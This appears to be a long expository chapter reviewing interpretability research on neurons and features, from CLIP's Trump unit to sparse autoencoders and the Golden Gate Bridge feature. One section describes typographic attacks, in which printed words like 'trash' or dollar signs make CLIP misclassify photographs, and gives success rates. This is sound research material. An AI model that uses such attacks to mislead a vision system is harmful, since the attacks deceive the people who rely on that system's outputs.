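The researchers paid most attention to one of the ten units. Some drawings of plain curves excited it to 24 standard deviations above its average. It responded to curves of many sizes, and their colour and brightness made little difference. Without the drawings, the researchers might have mistaken it for a clock unit, because many of the photographs that excited it most showed clocks.

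Conversely, a detector for part of an object can be mistaken for a curve detector. A unit in the next layer seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with some puzzling responses at other angles. Photographs showed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

The drawings also showed that changes a person would barely notice could alter a unit's response by several standard deviations. The units are therefore sensitive to some tiny changes in shape, even though they are invariant to large changes in colour.

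### Counting curves

Cammarata hand-labelled more than 800 pictures that covered the unit's whole range of activations, without seeing how strongly each one excited it. He sorted them into good curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle, and pictures with no curve.

Pictures that strongly excited the unit reliably contained curves, but many that weakly excited it did not seem to. The researchers made images showing which parts of these pictures had excited the unit, and found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had started to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real. The researchers concluded that the unit was a "superhuman curve detector" in these cases.

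This may be right, but the method is biased towards that conclusion. The images show what would excite the earlier units that contributed to the response, and many of those units respond most strongly to curves. The images could therefore show a curve even if a person would not find one in the original picture. A fairer check would be to ask people who had not seen the images to look for curves in enlarged versions of the original pictures.

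Good and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the unit's average activation. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy pictures that made the unit respond by mistake.

They did not report the unit's recall, because labelling errors would have distorted it. Suppose one picture in 1,000 contains a clear curve, and the labeller wrongly sees a curve in one in 100 of the others. A million pictures would then contain 1,000 real curves and 9,990 mistaken ones. A perfect curve detector would respond to only the 1,000 real ones, so its measured recall would be about 9%. This is a good reason not to trust a simple recall figure, but it also means the evidence for these units comes more from the drawings and the weights than from photographs.

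The ten units also leave gaps in the range of angles. Some units that respond to curves at two different angles help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, published in 2024, reports more curve detectors that fill gaps but do not correspond to single units, which is why an earlier search limited to single units missed them.

### Writing the weights by hand

Each curve detector gets its main inputs from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. The connection from a simpler curve detector with the same preferred angle is a five-by-five grid of weights, and the positive weights form the shape of a curve. The later detector therefore responds most when short pieces of curve appear at the right places along a longer one. The weights from simpler detectors that prefer the opposite angle are negative. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the preferred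 angle from one curve detector to the next.

To test whether they had understood this, the researchers chose all the weights for hundreds of new units themselves, writing a small computer program to fill them in across five layers leading up to curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares the resulting curve detectors with those in Inception V1 and finds that the two sets respond similarly to drawn curves of various angles and sizes.

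The handwritten curve detectors largely pass Marr's programming test. The objection that a program might do the same job by a different method does not apply to them, because the researchers took the method from the network's weights.

The handwritten units respond to drawn curves similarly to the originals, but the rest of the network may not be able to use them. A stricter test is to replace the originals with them and see how many photographs the network still classifies correctly. This would also help measure how much the researchers left out, because the original curve detectors have many small weights whose purpose Olah and colleagues did not understand. If these weights matter, accuracy should fall without them.

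Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week to understand the curve detectors, but spent months on them. That effort would be easier to justify if the results applied to other networks. Olah and colleagues saw similar curve detectors in AlexNet and two other networks, but called this evidence anecdotal because they had not checked whether the same weights produced the responses in each network.

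### Finding units in CLIP

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. Training adjusts the weights so that a picture's list matches the list for its own caption better than the lists for other captions. Captions on the internet often mention people, places and events, so recognising these in pictures helps with the matching. This is a plausible reason for CLIP to have a unit for a politician. Such a unit would be of little help to Inception V1, which sorts photographs mainly into kinds of animals and objects.

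Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of the picture network in four versions of CLIP, concentrating on a medium-sized version with 2,560 units in that layer. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the first example, the Spider-Man unit, when they looked at the pictures that activated different units most. The team then examined other units using the pictures that activated them most, synthetic images, and the English words that activated them most when printed in a picture. The picture network receives text only as part of a picture, so a response to a printed word means that the network has in some sense read it.

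For units that respond to one thing in several forms, ordinary synthetic images often merged the forms confusingly or showed only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore developed a way to steer the image towards a theme, such as faces, buildings or writing. They could then produce an image of a face and an image of text for the same unit.

They sorted the units they found into families, including people, emotions, regions of the world, holidays and art styles. They estimated that about 4% of units respond mainly to a region. These units often respond to the region's location on an unlabeled map, as well as to its cities, buildings, clothing and wildlife.

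The most striking units may not be typical, so the researchers also checked a sample of 50. They judged 38 (76%) to be interpretable and nine to respond to several unrelated things, and they found no meaning in the other three. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable units could reasonably be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The researchers relied on their own judgement and did not test it by predicting how the units would respond to new pictures. Judged this way, Gale and colleagues' Monarch unit would probably also have seemed interpretable.

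### The comparison with the 2005 cells

Goh and colleagues compared several of their units with cells in the human medial temporal lobe. They likened the Trump unit to the Bill Clinton cell, and a *Star Wars* unit to the cell that responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. They did not find a Jennifer Aniston unit. The closest was a unit for the television series *Friends* that also responds to her.

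"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" compares the Spider-Man unit to the Halle Berry cell, since both respond to photographs, drawings and text. The Spider-Man unit also responds to images of Peter Parker, the character's everyday identity, and to other heroes and villains from the films and comics.

The Spider-Man unit resembles the Berry cell only in part. It also responds to actual spiders and the word "spider", so part of what connects its pictures may be the word and not the character. The Berry cell did not respond to pictures of Catwoman played by someone else, which suggests a narrower preference. But the patient saw fewer than 100 pictures and names, while the CLIP researchers could search a huge collection for anything that activated their unit. A similar search might have shown that the Berry cell also responded to other cat costumes or other actresses.

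### What activates the Trump unit

Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. The unit responds to pictures and effigies of Trump, "Make America Great Again" hats, and references to his border wall. It responds more weakly to associates such as Steve Bannon and Mike Pence.

To see more than the strongest responses, the researchers divided the unit's range of activations into equal steps and took a fixed number of pictures from each step. They labelled about 650 pictures by hand. Because activations have no natural scale, the researchers measured them in standard deviations from zero. More than 90% of the pictures above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump.

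The unit's activation was most negative for musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, video games such as *Fortnite*, civil-rights activists such as Martin Luther King Jr., and rainbow flags. Because the sample contained only four pictures related to black and gay rights, the researchers also searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten pictures for each, without looking at the activations first. Most of these pictures produced activations about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Specific symbols, such as rainbow flags and photographs of King, produced more negative activations than general ones, such as a group of teenagers with raised fists.

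The researchers measured these negative values before the activation function, which turns them into zeros. Later parts of CLIP therefore receive the same signal from this unit for a rainbow flag as for any other picture with a negative activation. The values show that the weights leading to the unit make rainbow flags count as evidence against Trump, but the network can't use the unit to detect rainbow flags.

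The researchers also searched for photographs of 11 people, including Trump, giving a speech at a microphone, and kept only those that showed the person's face clearly. The unit's responses roughly followed how closely people associate each person with Trump. Because the settings were similar, a flag or a hat was less likely to explain the differences. Goh and colleagues describe such a unit as a landscape of associations in which the person is "the tallest peak".

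### Precision at the extreme

The figure of more than 90% measures precision only for the strongest activations. It does not measure recall, the fraction of Trump pictures that activate the unit that strongly. Recall could be very low, as with the Monarch unit. Most Trump pictures might produce weaker activations, in the same range as a much larger number of other pictures.

Goh and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that activations near zero are far more common than strong ones, so a rare category can have many misses that don't show up in their charts. Taking the same number of pictures from each step also hides how rare the strong activations are. The photographs of speeches help to check for misses, because the researchers started with pictures of Trump and then measured the unit's response. But these were clear pictures of his face, which are probably easier to recognise than a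 small figure in a crowd.

Another unit in the same study shows why the weaker responses matter. It responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", followed by African flags, country names and similar symbols. Its medium activations, which are much more common, seem to depend mainly on people's ethnicity. Someone who saw only the top pictures would call it a unit for a region and miss what usually activates it.

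The CLIP study therefore gives good evidence that the Trump unit responds to Trump in many forms, and that little else activates it as strongly. It does not report any experiment that silenced the unit or changed its activation. It also does not trace how earlier units produce the response, although the same researchers had done this for curve detectors. Tracing would be much harder for the Trump unit, because it is in the last convolutional layer and responds to faces, hats and slogans, each of which may depend on a different circuit.

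### A topic and not a concept

Goh and colleagues were more cautious about their units than the name "Donald Trump neuron" suggests. They point out that CLIP can recognise far more people than it has person units. It represents most of these people by combining units, which often stand for related things. The Trump unit, for example, helps represent Mike Pence.

Whether a person gets a unit seems to depend partly on chance and partly on how often the person appears in the training data and how strongly people react to them. OpenAI collected CLIP's data in 2019, when Trump was president. The researchers think that data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton unit as well. If so, the Trump unit reflects the internet in 2019 as well as how networks represent people.

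They also worried that the term "concept neuron" would encourage people to overinterpret the units, and preferred to think of them as visual versions of the topic features common in language models. A topic feature is active for a group of words that tend to appear together, such as those in articles about an election. On this view, Pence and the hats are part of what the unit represents, and its response to them is not a mistake.

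This description fits the evidence well, but it doesn't clearly separate the units from concept cells, which also respond to related people and places. The two may differ in how strongly they respond to each thing. When a concept cell responded to several things, Rey and colleagues usually could not tell from its firing which one the patient was seeing. The Trump unit responds much more strongly to Trump than to his associates. It therefore fits Bowers's definition of a grandmother cell, which allows weaker responses to similar things, better than most of those concept cells do.

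### What CLIP does with its units

Researchers can test whether the units are useful without removing any of them. Goh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard test, using the activations of CLIP's units. They limited it to an average of about three units per class. The right class was among its five best guesses for 56.4% of photographs, compared with 0.5% for five random guesses.

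This is poor by modern standards but impressive for so few units. Many of the units were useful for several classes. A bird unit, for instance, counted as evidence for magpies, jays and bald eagles. Bau and colleagues found something similar in a scene classifier, where the units that best matched human concepts tended to be important to many classes.

But the researchers had trained this classifier themselves, so it shows only that a few units contain useful information about each class, not that CLIP uses those units to match pictures with captions. Thomas and French's evidence from monkeys had the same weakness.

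Their study of emotions comes closer to CLIP's own behaviour. Ignoring some details, the score for a picture and a caption is

score = xᵀWy / (|x| |y|)

where x is the list of unit activations for the picture, y is the list of numbers for the caption, and W is a table of weights. For a fixed caption, Wy gives a weight for each picture unit. If the caption is "I feel bored" and the weight for a unit is large and positive, activating that unit will make the picture match the caption better.

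Goh and colleagues used this to find a few units that were important for each emotion. "Bored" combined a relaxed unit and a grumpy unit, and "surprised" combined celebration and shock. English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion units, and such combinations help to explain how CLIP can distinguish so many emotions. The researchers removed some of the units by hand, which probably made the combinations look neater than they are.

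The formula is an approximation, so they tested it by changing CLIP's activity directly. They took the most important unit for each of their emotion examples, raised its activation while CLIP processed a blank image, and found that the score for the matching emotion word rose. This shows that activating the unit is enough to move CLIP towards the word, but not that CLIP needs the unit or that the rest of each combination is correct. They do not report the same experiment with the Trump unit and the words "Donald Trump", although it would have been simple to do.

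### Typographic attacks

If the same unit responds to a picture of something and to its written name, a written word might be enough to make the network misclassify an image. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was using text to classify pictures and suggested testing this. The researchers stuck handwritten labels on objects such as an apple, and the wrong label often changed CLIP's answer.

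The researchers then tested these "typographic attacks" on a larger scale by printing a word eight times on each of 1,000 photographs. They counted an attack as a success only if it changed CLIP's first choice to the target class. They found some attacks by looking at what units responded to. One unit, for example, responded to piggy banks, dollar signs, and the words "price" and "cheap". They found other attacks by trying short class names.

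| Printed text | Intended class | Success rate | How they found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% | From a unit's responses |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% | From the class name |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | From a unit's responses |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% | From a unit's responses |

These results are for a classifier that the researchers trained on CLIP's activations. Before they added any text, it classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. The text changed only about 7 or 8% of each picture's pixels, and the best attack succeeded 97% of the time.

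The attacks are good evidence that studying units can reveal something useful about a network's behaviour. Few people would have guessed that dollar signs could make the network label a photograph a piggy bank, but the unit's responses suggested it. However, an attack changes the activations of many units, so its success doesn't show that the piggy-bank unit caused the error. The "shark" attack worked well even though nobody had used a unit to find it. The researchers could have tested the piggy-bank unit's role by silencing it and repeating the attack. If the dollar signs then no longer caused the error, that would be much stronger evidence that the error depended on this unit.

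### Silencing the Trump unit

The Trump unit remained a popular example, and Olah was still discussing it in a 2024 interview. Bocini (2025) intervened on the unit, number 89, in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis written at Harvard that tested it and nine others from the same layer of the same CLIP model. His supervisor was Gabriel Kreiman, who had found the Bill Clinton cell in 2002.

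Bocini first compared the unit's responses to pictures of Trump with its responses to other pictures. On a scale where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means almost complete separation, the unit scored 1.000. All the other units scored at least 0.999, so this measure was useless for telling them apart. The high scores were not surprising, because he had picked the ten units partly for being highly selective.

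He then set the unit's activation to zero for pictures of Trump and, in a separate test, doubled it. Each time, he measured how far this moved the list of 640 numbers that CLIP produces for a picture. The Trump unit scored 0.279, the second highest of the ten, where zero means no movement. That score corresponds to an average shift of roughly 30% of the list's original length as a vector.

So the unit affects CLIP's output, and by a lot for one unit out of 2,560. But the score measures only the size of the shift, not its direction. CLIP divides by the length of the list when it compares a picture with a caption, so a change that only made the list longer or shorter would not affect the match. Bocini did not test whether pictures of Trump matched his name less well without the unit. If they did, testing whether CLIP still recognised Pence and Bannon would help show whether it uses the unit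 for Trump alone or for the whole topic.

The thesis also casts some doubt on the unit's invariance. Bocini added noise to the pictures, shuffled parts of them, or made small changes designed to disrupt the unit, and kept only the altered pictures in which people could still recognise Trump. He then scored the stability of the unit's average activation, with 1 meaning no change and 0.5 meaning it had halved or doubled. The Trump unit scored 0.239. It may respond to Trump in photographs, cartoons and slogans, but the strength of its response can change greatly when a picture is altered, even if people can still recognise him.

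Finally, he used a computer to create images that activated the unit as strongly as possible. They activated it more strongly than any of his pictures of Trump, but they looked like abstract patterns, and nobody who saw them recognised Trump. This is partly because his method did little to keep the images natural, whereas Goh and colleagues had steered theirs towards recognisable themes. Such patterns presumably almost never occur in ordinary photographs, so the claim that the strongest activations nearly always mean Trump still holds for pictures like those in CLIP's training data, but not for every picture that someone could make.

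## From neurons to features, 2021 to 2026

CLIP can recognise far more things than it has units, and some of its units respond to several unrelated things. These polysemantic units are a bigger problem in language models, where neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare. Many researchers therefore switched from looking for neurons to looking for features, which are properties of the input that a network may represent as directions across many neurons.

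### Three features in two neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so they overlap, and each feature slightly interferes with the others.

Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to represent cats, cars and volcanoes. Only two directions at right angles fit in a plane, but three directions fit if they are 120 degrees apart:

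| Present in the picture | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Volcano | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Someone looking only at the pictures that activate each neuron most would find a cat neuron and a car neuron but no volcano neuron, although the network represents volcanoes just as well as cats. If we rotate all three directions by 30 degrees, a cat produces (0.87, 0.5), a car (−0.87, 0.5) and a volcano (0, −1). The second neuron now responds equally to cats and cars, so it is polysemantic, but the two neurons together hold the same information as before.

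A later layer can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's row of the table, adding the products, and turning negative sums into zero. If only a cat is present, the cat feature scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, which becomes zero, so the result is correct. A cat and a car together produce activations of (0.5, 0.87), and each feature scores 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and the network detects none of them.

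The squared errors add up to 0 when one feature is present, 0.5 when two are and 3 when all three are. If each feature appears independently in 1% of pictures, two rarely appear together, and the average error is about 0.00015. A network with one neuron for cats, one for cars and none for volcanoes would have an average error of 0.01, about 66 times as much. If each feature appeared in half of all pictures, overlaps would be so common that leaving out volcanoes would give a lower average error (0.50 against 0.56).

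Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that they behaved much like this. A network with two neurons and five features of unequal importance represented only the two most important features if all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each feature produces a faint signal for its neighbours, much like Földiák's "ghosts". The networks learned to subtract a small amount from every score, which removes faint signals.

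Larger layers have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The small networks also tended to overlap features that never occurred together. This tendency could help explain why Inception V1 keeps information about cars in units that respond mainly to dogs, since few photographs show both.

These networks were tiny, and Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still gives the same two conditions for superposition: features must be sparse, and the network must be able to tolerate some interference. It suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. But training will provide a cleaner direction for a feature only if confusing it with other features makes the network worse at its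 training task, and a feature can be very important for safety while having little effect on performance at that task.

Individual neurons can still be meaningful under superposition. Elhage and colleagues point out that an activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons. This fits the finding that units in image classifiers match human concepts more often than random mixtures of units do. But some parts of a network have no activation function, and features there are no more likely to line up with a single coordinate than with any other direction.

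### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Before this, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how easily researchers could misread a neuron in a language model. The final layer of BERT, a Google model, represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers. The team treated each number as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences that activated it most.

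Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as one by Johnny Cash. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were about events on particular dates, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Among sentences from novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections could have confidently reported that the neuron was for song titles, historical events or taking things out of pockets, depending on the collection.

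To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the top ones or a random sample. Two annotators checked each group.

| Sentences shown | Groups | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were therefore real, but they were just as common for random directions as for neurons, as Szegedy and colleagues had suspected from looking at pictures. The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of sentences.

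Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this happens because BERT puts similar sentences close together and each collection fills a different region of the space. The sentences furthest in any direction will often be close neighbours with something in common, but the neighbours will differ between collections. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

Some neurons did have a consistent relationship with particular words. For common words, the researchers sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a word, it did so in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. The 768 numbers don't come straight from an activation function, so there was little reason to expect single ones to be special, and neurons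 elsewhere in BERT might have shown more consistent patterns.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that some neurons may not be subject to the illusion because their function is to make the model predict a particular next word. The examples that activated these neurons most came from at least two collections of text, which is a sensible check but covers only the strongest activations.

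### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing beforehand what they are. A popular method is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activations of another network, whereas the autoencoder in the cat study rebuilt pictures.

It has two steps. The first calculates an activation for each of many candidate features:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

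Here x is the list of activations from the network under study, eᵢ is a list of weights for feature i, and bᵢ is a constant. The second step rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation (a further constant is left out here):

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the average of

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

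The first part is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity term, which penalizes using many features at once. A larger λ strengthens this penalty. The penalty includes the lengths |dᵢ| because training could otherwise make it negligible by shrinking the feature activations and making the directions very long.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions from the table and uses them for both steps, with every bᵢ set to −0.1. The two neurons produce (0.9, 0.1). The cat feature's activation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.8. The sums for cars and volcanoes are −0.46 and −0.64, so both activations are zero. The rebuilt activations are 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 0), and the squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If λ is 0.1, the sparsity term is 0.08 and the loss is 0.10. The autoencoder has replaced two numbers that were hard to interpret with one active feature,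 "cat", and introduced a small error.

Nobody labels the features during training. Researchers name them afterwards by looking at what activates them, just as they do with neurons.

The sparsity term can also produce features that the original network doesn't use. A cat and a car together give (0.5, 0.87). Rebuilding this exactly from the cat and car features requires an activation of 1 for each, so the penalized activations total 2. A single extra feature pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would need an activation of only 1. If cats and cars often appeared together, the autoencoder might therefore learn a "cat and car" feature even if the network always treated them separately.

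### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They took activations from halfway through the model and trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the originals. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were not active for any of the 10 million tokens tested.

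One of the other features became a well-known example, as the Aniston and Trump neurons had. It responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several other languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

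When they then fixed the feature at ten times the highest activation they had seen, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a version with the feature turned up online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and a love story it wrote was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison writes in his *Golden Gate Claude* that he asked it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

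This is good evidence on whether the feature responds to the bridge. The responses across languages and pictures are more varied than those in most studies of single units. But the researchers acknowledge that they could not rigorously measure recall, partly because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of text about a given subject.

The evidence that the feature responds to little else is weaker. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). The strongest activations nearly all referred to the bridge, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks and other bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time the feature is active, which is the same problem the Monarch unit had.

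Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations affect the model most, and that rounding small ones down to zero need not make the rebuilt activations much worse. A participant in the discussion of *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests ignoring activations below about half the maximum. Ignoring them would make the feature's name more accurate, but researchers would then have to explain the model's behaviour without them.

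Turning the feature up helps test whether the model uses it. The researchers had named the feature only from what activated it, and the model's answers changed in a way that matched the name. We would not expect this if the feature were only correlated with the bridge. The experiment shows that the feature can push the model's answers towards the bridge, but not that the model needs the feature to answer questions about the bridge. Ten times the feature's maximum is also far outside the normal range, and the model may behave there in ways that it otherwise never would.

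A feature for errors in computer code provides a closer test of normal use. When the researchers set it to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that code with a bug would have given without the bug. The feature therefore seems to affect how the model handles real errors, although a large negative value is a bigger change than removing the feature.

None of these experiments explains how earlier layers turn Greek words and photographs into the same feature.

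### The same kind of finding with a new unit

Researchers found and described the bridge feature in much the same way as the Aniston and Trump neurons. They picked an unusually clear example out of millions, named it after what activated it most, and ran further tests of the name. As with the neurons, the evidence has gaps at weaker activations, and we can't infer much about typical cases from a famous example.

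Features have advantages over neurons as units of analysis. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features from the smallest autoencoder with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, so the autoencoder's features were not just copies of neurons. In a comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons, they also found the features significantly easier to interpret on average. This comparison is more informative than the bridge example because the researchers did not choose the features for their clarity.

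But a feature depends on the autoencoder as well as on the model, unlike the Aniston cell, which existed before anyone recorded from it, or the Trump unit, which is one of CLIP's own channels. An autoencoder with more features can have separate ones for rarer things, and the three autoencoders divided the same activity in different ways. Increasing activity along a feature's direction shows that the model is sensitive to that direction, but not that the model's own computation uses it as a unit.

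### Descriptions written by machine

Nobody can read examples for millions of features, or even for all the neurons in a modest language model, so in 2023 OpenAI automated the work. It gave its model GPT-4 pieces of text marked with a neuron's activations and had it write a short description of what the neuron responded to. A model given only the description then predicted the neuron's activation for each token of other text. The description's score was based on the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

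OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Just over 1,000 descriptions, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. Most scored poorly, perhaps because the descriptions were bad or because most of the neurons have no short description, as we would expect from superposition.

Later in 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested some of the descriptions that had scored best. They checked whether each neuron responded to all the text that fitted its description and to no other text, and whether changing the neuron's activation affected how the model used the concept described. Even these descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons' activations had little or no effect on how the model used the concepts.

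In image models, programs usually choose a label from a fixed list, as Network Dissection does. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked how far we can trust the label that scores best. They noticed that this is machine learning in reverse. Training looks for a network that matches a human concept, while labelling looks for a concept that matches a neuron. They could therefore use a standard result from learning theory. If a program tests m concepts on n randomly chosen pictures, then with probability at least 1 − δ every measured accuracy is within

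r = √(ln(2m/δ) / 2n)

of its true value. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023. The chosen concept's true accuracy is then at most 0.046 below that of the best concept on the list.

Other measures have much weaker guarantees for rare concepts. For the area under the ROC curve, the measure used for the Aniston neuron, the 2n in the formula becomes 2nρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of pictures that show the concept. If ρ is 0.001, about 10 of the 10,000 pictures show it, and r rises to 0.73. This guarantees almost nothing, since the area is always between 0 and 1.

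Accuracy is not a better measure, because it can be high even when the concept is absent from most of the inputs that activate the neuron. In one of the researchers' simulations, a neuron is active for 5% of inputs and the concept is present in 0.1%. The neuron responds to 90% of the inputs that contain the concept, and its accuracy is 95%, but its precision is only 1.8%. Testing more pictures would give a very reliable estimate of the accuracy, but that figure is not very useful.

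Yan and colleagues also measured how stable labels are. They randomly resampled a set of pictures 100 times, with repeats allowed, and relabelled each neuron each time. For each neuron, they then collected labels, starting with the most common, until these covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. The fewer labels this took, the more stable the neuron's label. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, Network Dissection gave fairly stable and concrete labels. A newer method, CLIP-Dissect, gave more varied ones, including "fostering" and "bibliographic".

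Many earlier studies could have used this easy check, but it would not have exposed the illusion in BERT. Every random sample would still have come from the Quora questions, so neuron 221 would probably have looked like a song neuron nearly every time. A label that is stable across samples of one collection can still be wrong on another. Faithfulness here means only that the label matches the neuron's activations, so neither test shows what the neuron does in the network.

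### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

By 2025, researchers were comparing sparse autoencoders with much simpler methods. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues tested several ways to make a language model write about a chosen concept. Simply asking the model worked best, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. The researchers also tested ways to detect whether text contains a concept. They averaged the activations for text with the concept and subtracted the average for text without it, and the resulting direction detected the concept better than sparse autoencoders did.

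Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues looked for conditions in which sparse autoencoders would help classify text, such as when there are few examples or many wrong labels. The autoencoders sometimes did better than standard methods on a particular dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against using autoencoders to search for unknown features. Both simpler methods require someone to name the concept first, but an autoencoder could find a feature for errors in code in Claude 3 Sonnet without anyone suspecting it existed. The comparisons do show that a feature can have a clear label and a striking demonstration and still not be the best way to detect or change something.

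Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson and colleagues raised a more basic doubt by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, but their features had interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. One likely reason is that text already has structure. The word "bridge" produces the same numbers at the start of a random network every time it appears, so an autoencoder can find a "bridge" feature that the network never learned.

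The cat study had compared its trained units with units from before training. Without such a comparison, a high interpretability score can't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned. The bridge feature probably does reflect learning, because a random network has no way to connect Greek text with a photograph. But many features respond mainly to a single word, and for those the objection is serious.

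### Grandmother cells in a model of tables

Sparse autoencoders also take a lot of computation to train, which is one reason some researchers have gone back to plain neurons. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for such cells in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Knauer and Rodner gave the model records from a hospital emergency department and asked it to predict, for example, whether a patient would soon need intensive care. The concepts they tested were diagnostic codes, such as those for transport accidents.

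For each of 2,304 neurons and each concept, they measured how much the neuron's activation revealed about whether the patient had that diagnosis. They then calculated

surprisal = −ln(share of neurons that reveal at least as much)

The most informative neuron has a surprisal of ln 2,304, or 7.74. A neuron's selectivity for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the concepts. A neuron with surprisals of 6, 1 and 1, for instance, has a selectivity of 6/8, or 0.75, for the first concept, while a grandmother cell would have a selectivity close to 1 for its concept.

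For each prediction task, they picked the neuron and concept with the best combination of the two measures. The ranks below follow from the surprisals.

| Prediction | Diagnosis | Neuron's rank for that diagnosis | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 5th | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 7th | 0.62 | 0.006 |
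| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 7th | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 1st | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four results were statistically significant, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found moderately selective neurons but no grandmother cells. Even the most selective neuron was only the fifth most informative about congenital malformations, though the four more informative neurons were less specific to that diagnosis. The scores also depend on the list of concepts, because a shorter list leaves fewer other surprisals to divide by.

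A follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), searched the 4,608 neurons of a newer version of TabPFN. It replaced the surprisal with a direct measure of shared information and tested significance by shuffling the diagnoses among patients, which requires weaker assumptions. Fewer than 1% of the neurons (at most 46) were significantly informative about a particular diagnosis and selective for it.

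This time the best neurons were for conditions such as heart failure, obesity and depression, and none were for congenital malformations or transport accidents. The new version of the model may represent diagnoses differently, but the researchers had also changed the measure and excluded every diagnosis with fewer than 100 cases. If the earlier results depended on a few patients with a rare diagnosis, those neurons' labels would be the kind that Yan and colleagues warn about.

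Neither study removed any neurons, so it is still unknown whether TabPFN uses the selective ones to make its predictions.

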